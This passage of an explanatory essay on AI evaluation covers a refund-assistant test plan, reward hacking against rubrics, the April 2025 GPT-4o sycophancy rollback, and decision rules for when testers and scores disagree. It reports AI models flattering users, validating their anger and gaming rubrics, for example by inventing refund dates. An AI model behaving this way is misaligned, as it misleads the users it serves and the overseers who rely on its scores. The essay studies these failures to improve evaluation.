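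None of the 100 requests from impostors succeeded, but a test that small can't rule out that about 3 percent of new impostors would succeed. The lock on the refund tool gives better assurance than the test result. In the pilot, the gap between the assistant and the staff is 2 percentage points with a margin of error of about 7, so the assistant could be slightly better or clearly worse.

The sheet should also name the version of the model, the instructions, the judge and the rubric. Without those, nobody could tell next year whether a higher pass rate came from a better assistant or an easier test.

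Once the assistant is live, someone reads 10 to 20 unusual conversations a week and at least 100 new ones every two to four weeks, as *AI Evals* suggests. In the second month, the reader notices that the assistant treats gift recipients like thieves because their names don't match the order. The shop adds gifts to the test as a new type of request. Once the assistant handles nearly all of these requests, the shop adds them to the old tests it reruns after every change to check that nothing it fixed has broken again.

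### Cost, speed and comparability

The people in this plan spend about 70 hours reading, at three to five minutes per transcript. That is a lot for a small shop, but much of the reading only has to be done once. Commey estimates that human grading costs $1,000 or more per thousand outputs and an LLM judge costs $10 to $50. By these rough figures, each round of grading the 3,600 conversations on four criteria would cost the shop at most about $720 with an LLM judge and $3,600 or more with people.

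Running the assistant may cost more than grading it. In the *InclusionMed* comparison, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Luna had almost the same overall score, but an average task cost $1.51 with Kimi K3 and 6.4 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna. At those prices, 3,600 runs would cost about $5,400 with Kimi K3 and $230 with GPT-5.6 Luna. The medical tasks are probably longer than refund requests, so the ratio between the two costs is more useful to the shop than the dollar amounts.

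A company can also do much less. At minimum, *AI Evals* suggests that one expert spend 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs after each major change. It also reports that evaluation and error analysis took 60 to 80 percent of development time in its two writers' own projects. They teach a course on the subject, and their figure includes ordinary debugging, so a company shouldn't treat it as a target. An LLM judge is worth maintaining only for failures that persist after the obvious fixes.

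The plan is slow the first time and faster afterwards, because the shop can run the automatic tests overnight after each change and needs new labels only when the judge, the rubric or the style of the replies changes. Anthropic says that teams with such tests can adopt a new model in days, while others need weeks. The company gives no data for this claim and benefits when customers upgrade quickly, but the claim is plausible, since a team without tests has to repeat its checks by hand.

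Scores from different companies are harder to compare. If one shop reports 92 percent and a rival reports 95, the rival may just have an easier rubric. Published rubrics help because outsiders can apply them to other companies' products, as the study of Google's summaries did with OpenAI's criteria. But few evaluations are open enough for that. Of the 388 medical benchmarks that *InclusionMed* collected, only 104 came with enough material to repeat them directly. A customer comparing the two shops would need a third party to run both assistants on the same requests.

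### Teams that tune to their own rubric

A team that sees its rubric scores every day will learn to raise them, whether or not that helps its customers. If the shop's rubric gives points for stating a refund date, the assistant may start to invent dates. The danger is greater when developers train a model directly on rubric grades. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is about this problem, called reward hacking, in which the score rises but the answers don't improve.

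It is hard to tell tuning from real ability in HealthBench Professional scores. In the *InclusionMed* results for the ten leading models, one of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, scored highest in each of the six categories of medical expertise. OpenAI wrote the test and its GPT-5.4 graded the answers, so the models could have benefited from training towards the same standards or from a judge that scores its own family more generously. The same two models came only seventh and ninth on *PhysicianBench*, but that benchmark tests work in patient records, and the models may be better at giving written answers.

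As a simple precaution, the shop can keep a set of requests that the developers never see and replace part of it every few months. Length adjustments like the one in HealthBench Professional stop a model from gaining points by writing more. The shop should also track something outside the rubric, such as how many customers contact it again about the same refund. If the pass rate rises from 92 to 97 percent but just as many customers come back, the assistant has probably improved on the test without getting better at handling refunds.

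## What should decide a release when scores and testers disagree?

In April 2025, a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, did well on almost every measure, but some of OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about it. OpenAI released it because of those results and regretted the decision within days.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed the update. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them when it should correct them.) Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model to get a feel for it, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and the company looked at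 their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage.

The automated tests of a new version of GPT‑4o generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like it, but some testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

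By OpenAI's account, no testers explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests either, though some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give a different account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

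Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem but never recorded it as a formal finding. The difference matters because a company can write a test for "it praises bad ideas" but not for "it feels off".

### Why the numbers looked good

None of OpenAI's launch tests tracked sycophancy. The company had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made them part of the launch process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

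The user trial measured whether people liked the model, and people tend to like flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that would disagree with them. Those with the sycophantic model rated its answers 9 percent higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. Anyone choosing between the models by ratings and return visits alone would have picked the sycophantic one.

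OpenAI had also begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training. The update therefore trained the model to earn approval, which the trial also measured. A good trial result partly confirmed that the training had worked, so it was weak evidence that the model had become more useful.

An experiment at Meta shows how far users' reactions and helpfulness scores can diverge. Users of Meta's assistant can mark a reply with a heart, and about one reply in 1,000 gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained two versions of a model to earn more hearts and tested each on at least a million live prompts. The moderate version got 9.7 percent more hearts than the original and the aggressive one 28 percent more. But their helpfulness scores, given by a separate grader trained on human annotators' judgements, fell by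 4 and 16 percent respectively. The aggressive version also learned to say goodbye too often, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation. Han and colleagues recommend using predictions of how many hearts a model will earn in release decisions only alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

Short trials can also miss the effects of flattery, which may please people for a week and harm them over months. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) explains that companies can rarely keep a comparison group on an old model long enough to observe such outcomes. Even long-term use would be ambiguous evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages, so a company that measured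 success by counting messages would have recorded these conversations as successes.

The ratings may not have been the main cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that fresher data and changes to memory may have contributed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models at each stage of training. The models were about as sycophantic before training on human preferences as after it, and that training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons.

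*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found only a modest preference for agreement in three datasets of human choices. People chose the more agreeable answer 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. But when Chatbot Arena users made an invalid moral claim, the gap was 23.4 points. Giving a model a profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, which fits OpenAI's remark that memory sometimes made the problem worse. Neither study examined OpenAI's own ratings, but they suggest that a company that removed such ratings from training would still need to test for sycophancy.

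### What OpenAI and others changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let volunteers try some versions early and give more weight to hands-on testing. Most importantly, it promised to block a launch because of qualitative signals even when the A/B test looked good.

OpenAI has carried out the part about measurement. On its sycophancy test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 14.5 and the two main versions of GPT-5 scored 5.2 and 4, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reports that in early live use, OpenAI found that sycophancy fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying ones.

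OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes further alignment tests that the model had to pass before OpenAI's staff could use it, followed by a period of restricted use. Simulated users also held long conversations with the model to test for emotional reliance, and graders checked every reply instead of only the last, which is a better way to find problems that build up slowly. But all these tests produce scores, and they don't show that a tester's concern can now stop a launch when the scores are good.

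Commercial pressure could make this difficult. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored in April was also sycophantic, and that the company kept it because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" because the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. One goal was to increase daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

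Scores and testers still disagree. The Astra system card, published in September 2026, reports improvements in all six categories of tests for users under 18. Five weeks later, the child safety group Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas of ChatGPT for Teens (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Both findings can be right, because the system card compares the model with its predecessor, while Common Sense Media judged whether the product was safe enough.

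Other companies differ in what they measure. Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes Meta's work on chatbot characters, treats increases in engagement during one-week trials as the "primary indicators of success". *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) predicts engagement, but only to choose which versions of a chatbot should get a live trial, "never as a launch criterion". It still bases the launch decision on randomised trials and human review.

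### How much is a vague objection worth?

The April update is limited evidence for trusting testers over scores. The case is famous because OpenAI's testers turned out to be right, and a company has little reason to publish a post-mortem about a launch that testers disliked and users didn't mind. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, writes that odd-feeling models are common and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them. If testers have vague concerns about most versions, such a concern is little evidence that a particular version is bad.

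A calculation with invented figures shows what a company needs to know. Suppose 5 percent of the versions that reach this stage have a serious defect, and testers object to 60 percent of the defective versions and 20 percent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 versions, 50 are defective and 950 are sound. The testers object to 30 of the defective ones and 190 of the sound ones, so

chance of a defect after an objection = 30 / (30 + 190) = 13.6%

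The objection almost triples the chance of a defect, but the version is still probably sound. Whether to delay depends on the costs. If a delay would avert the harm, it is worthwhile when

13.6% × cost of the harm > cost of the delay

which means that the harm must be more than about seven times as costly as the delay. If the delay would find and fix only half of the defects, the harm must be about 15 times as costly.

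Of the 780 versions the testers don't object to, 20 (2.6 percent) are defective. Delaying one of these 780 is worthwhile only if the harm from releasing a defective version is more than 39 times as bad as the delay. The testers' opinion should change the decision when the harm is between 7 and 39 times as bad as the delay. The company should launch despite an objection if the harm is below that range, and investigate every version further if the harm is above it, even if the testers don't object.

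The result depends heavily on how often testers object to sound versions. An objection raises the chance of a defect from 5 percent to only 5.9 percent if they object to half of those versions, but to 39 percent if they object to one in 20. A company can estimate this rate only by recording every objection and the outcome of every launch, including those that went well. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, far too few for a precise estimate, so it would need to include versions it tested but never released.

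A win in the user trial should reduce concern about a defect only if the trial could have detected it. If sycophantic versions win as often as sound ones, a win leaves the chance that this version is sycophantic at 13.6 percent. If 90 percent of sycophantic versions win and only 60 percent of sound ones do, a win raises that chance to 19 percent. The same win would be reassuring about other defects, such as slow replies.

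### Weighted total, veto or targeted test

A developer can settle a disagreement by giving each signal a weight and launching if the total is high enough. This is quick and consistent, and it prevents one person from stopping a launch over taste. It also suits researchers, who Lambert says tend to trust measurements over gut feeling. He estimates that OpenAI checked hundreds of signals before the April launch. If there were 200 with equal weights, the testers' opinion would count for half a percent of the total.

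A weighted total can also count one preference several times. Thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side choices and return visits may all rise when a model flatters users, so three good results can amount to one piece of evidence. Good scores can also outweigh a severe error in the total unless the company sets a separate limit for that error, as the shop did for refunds to the wrong person.

The opposite approach is to let testers veto a launch. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) thinks the company's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials override the vibe checks. OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative signals comes close to a veto, although no individual tester gets the final say.

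With the figures above, a veto would stop 30 of the 50 defective versions, but also 190 sound ones. Managers with growth targets will also press testers to explain why they are holding up a model that users like, and a tester who can't explain a feeling that something is wrong may stop mentioning it. If that pressure halved objections to defective and sound versions alike, an objection would be as informative as before, but 35 defective versions would get through instead of 20. Testers should therefore write down their objections before they see the trial results, and should not report to the person responsible for growth.

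A better rule for most launches is that when testers object, the company pauses, works out what they have noticed and measures it before deciding. Lambert supports this reasoning by quoting Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, who said that when data and anecdotes disagree, it is usually because the company isn't measuring the right thing. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* likewise treats the lack of a sycophancy test as a sign that OpenAI released the update too early.

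Suppose the targeted test catches 80 percent of the defective versions it examines and wrongly fails 10 percent of the sound ones. For the same 1,000 versions, all with good scores, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Defective versions released | Sound versions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted total in which testers count for little | 50 | 0 |
| Tester's veto | 20 | 190 |
| Objection triggers a targeted test | 26 | 19 |

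The veto stops six more defective versions than the targeted test but holds back 177 more versions in total. Leaving aside the time the test takes, the veto is the better rule only if one defect does about 30 times as much harm as one delay. A defect could be that harmful in a model that advises people in a mental health crisis, but this is very unlikely in one that formats spreadsheets.

Such a test for sycophancy would not have required more users. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the 11 models they tested told the writer that he or she was not in the wrong in 51 percent of cases. OpenAI could have given posts like these to the old and new versions and compared the results. It would also have needed cases in which the user was right, because agreement with a valid claim isn't sycophancy, as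 Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out.

This rule is weakest where a tester's feeling has to be turned into a test. A team in a hurry may choose a test that the model is likely to pass, so the tester who objected should confirm that it covers the concern. Some objections are too vague to test at first. Suppose a supervisor at the online shop says that a new version of the refund assistant "sounds pushy" but can't say why. The shop should ask her to mark the conversations that bothered her. A colleague who reads them might notice that the assistant offers a voucher before it mentions a refund. The shop can then count how often this happens in 100 new conversations with each version, with the version labels hidden.

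If nobody can find a pattern, the shop should set a deadline for the search, since otherwise a vague objection could block the release indefinitely. When the deadline passes, it could offer the new version to a few volunteers, as OpenAI proposed for some updates, and have someone read their conversations every day. Such a trial is reasonable when the shop can undo the harm, for example by paying a refund a customer was owed. It is less suitable for a chatbot that people ask for personal advice. OpenAI could restore the old model in a day, but it could not undo what people had done on the new one's advice.
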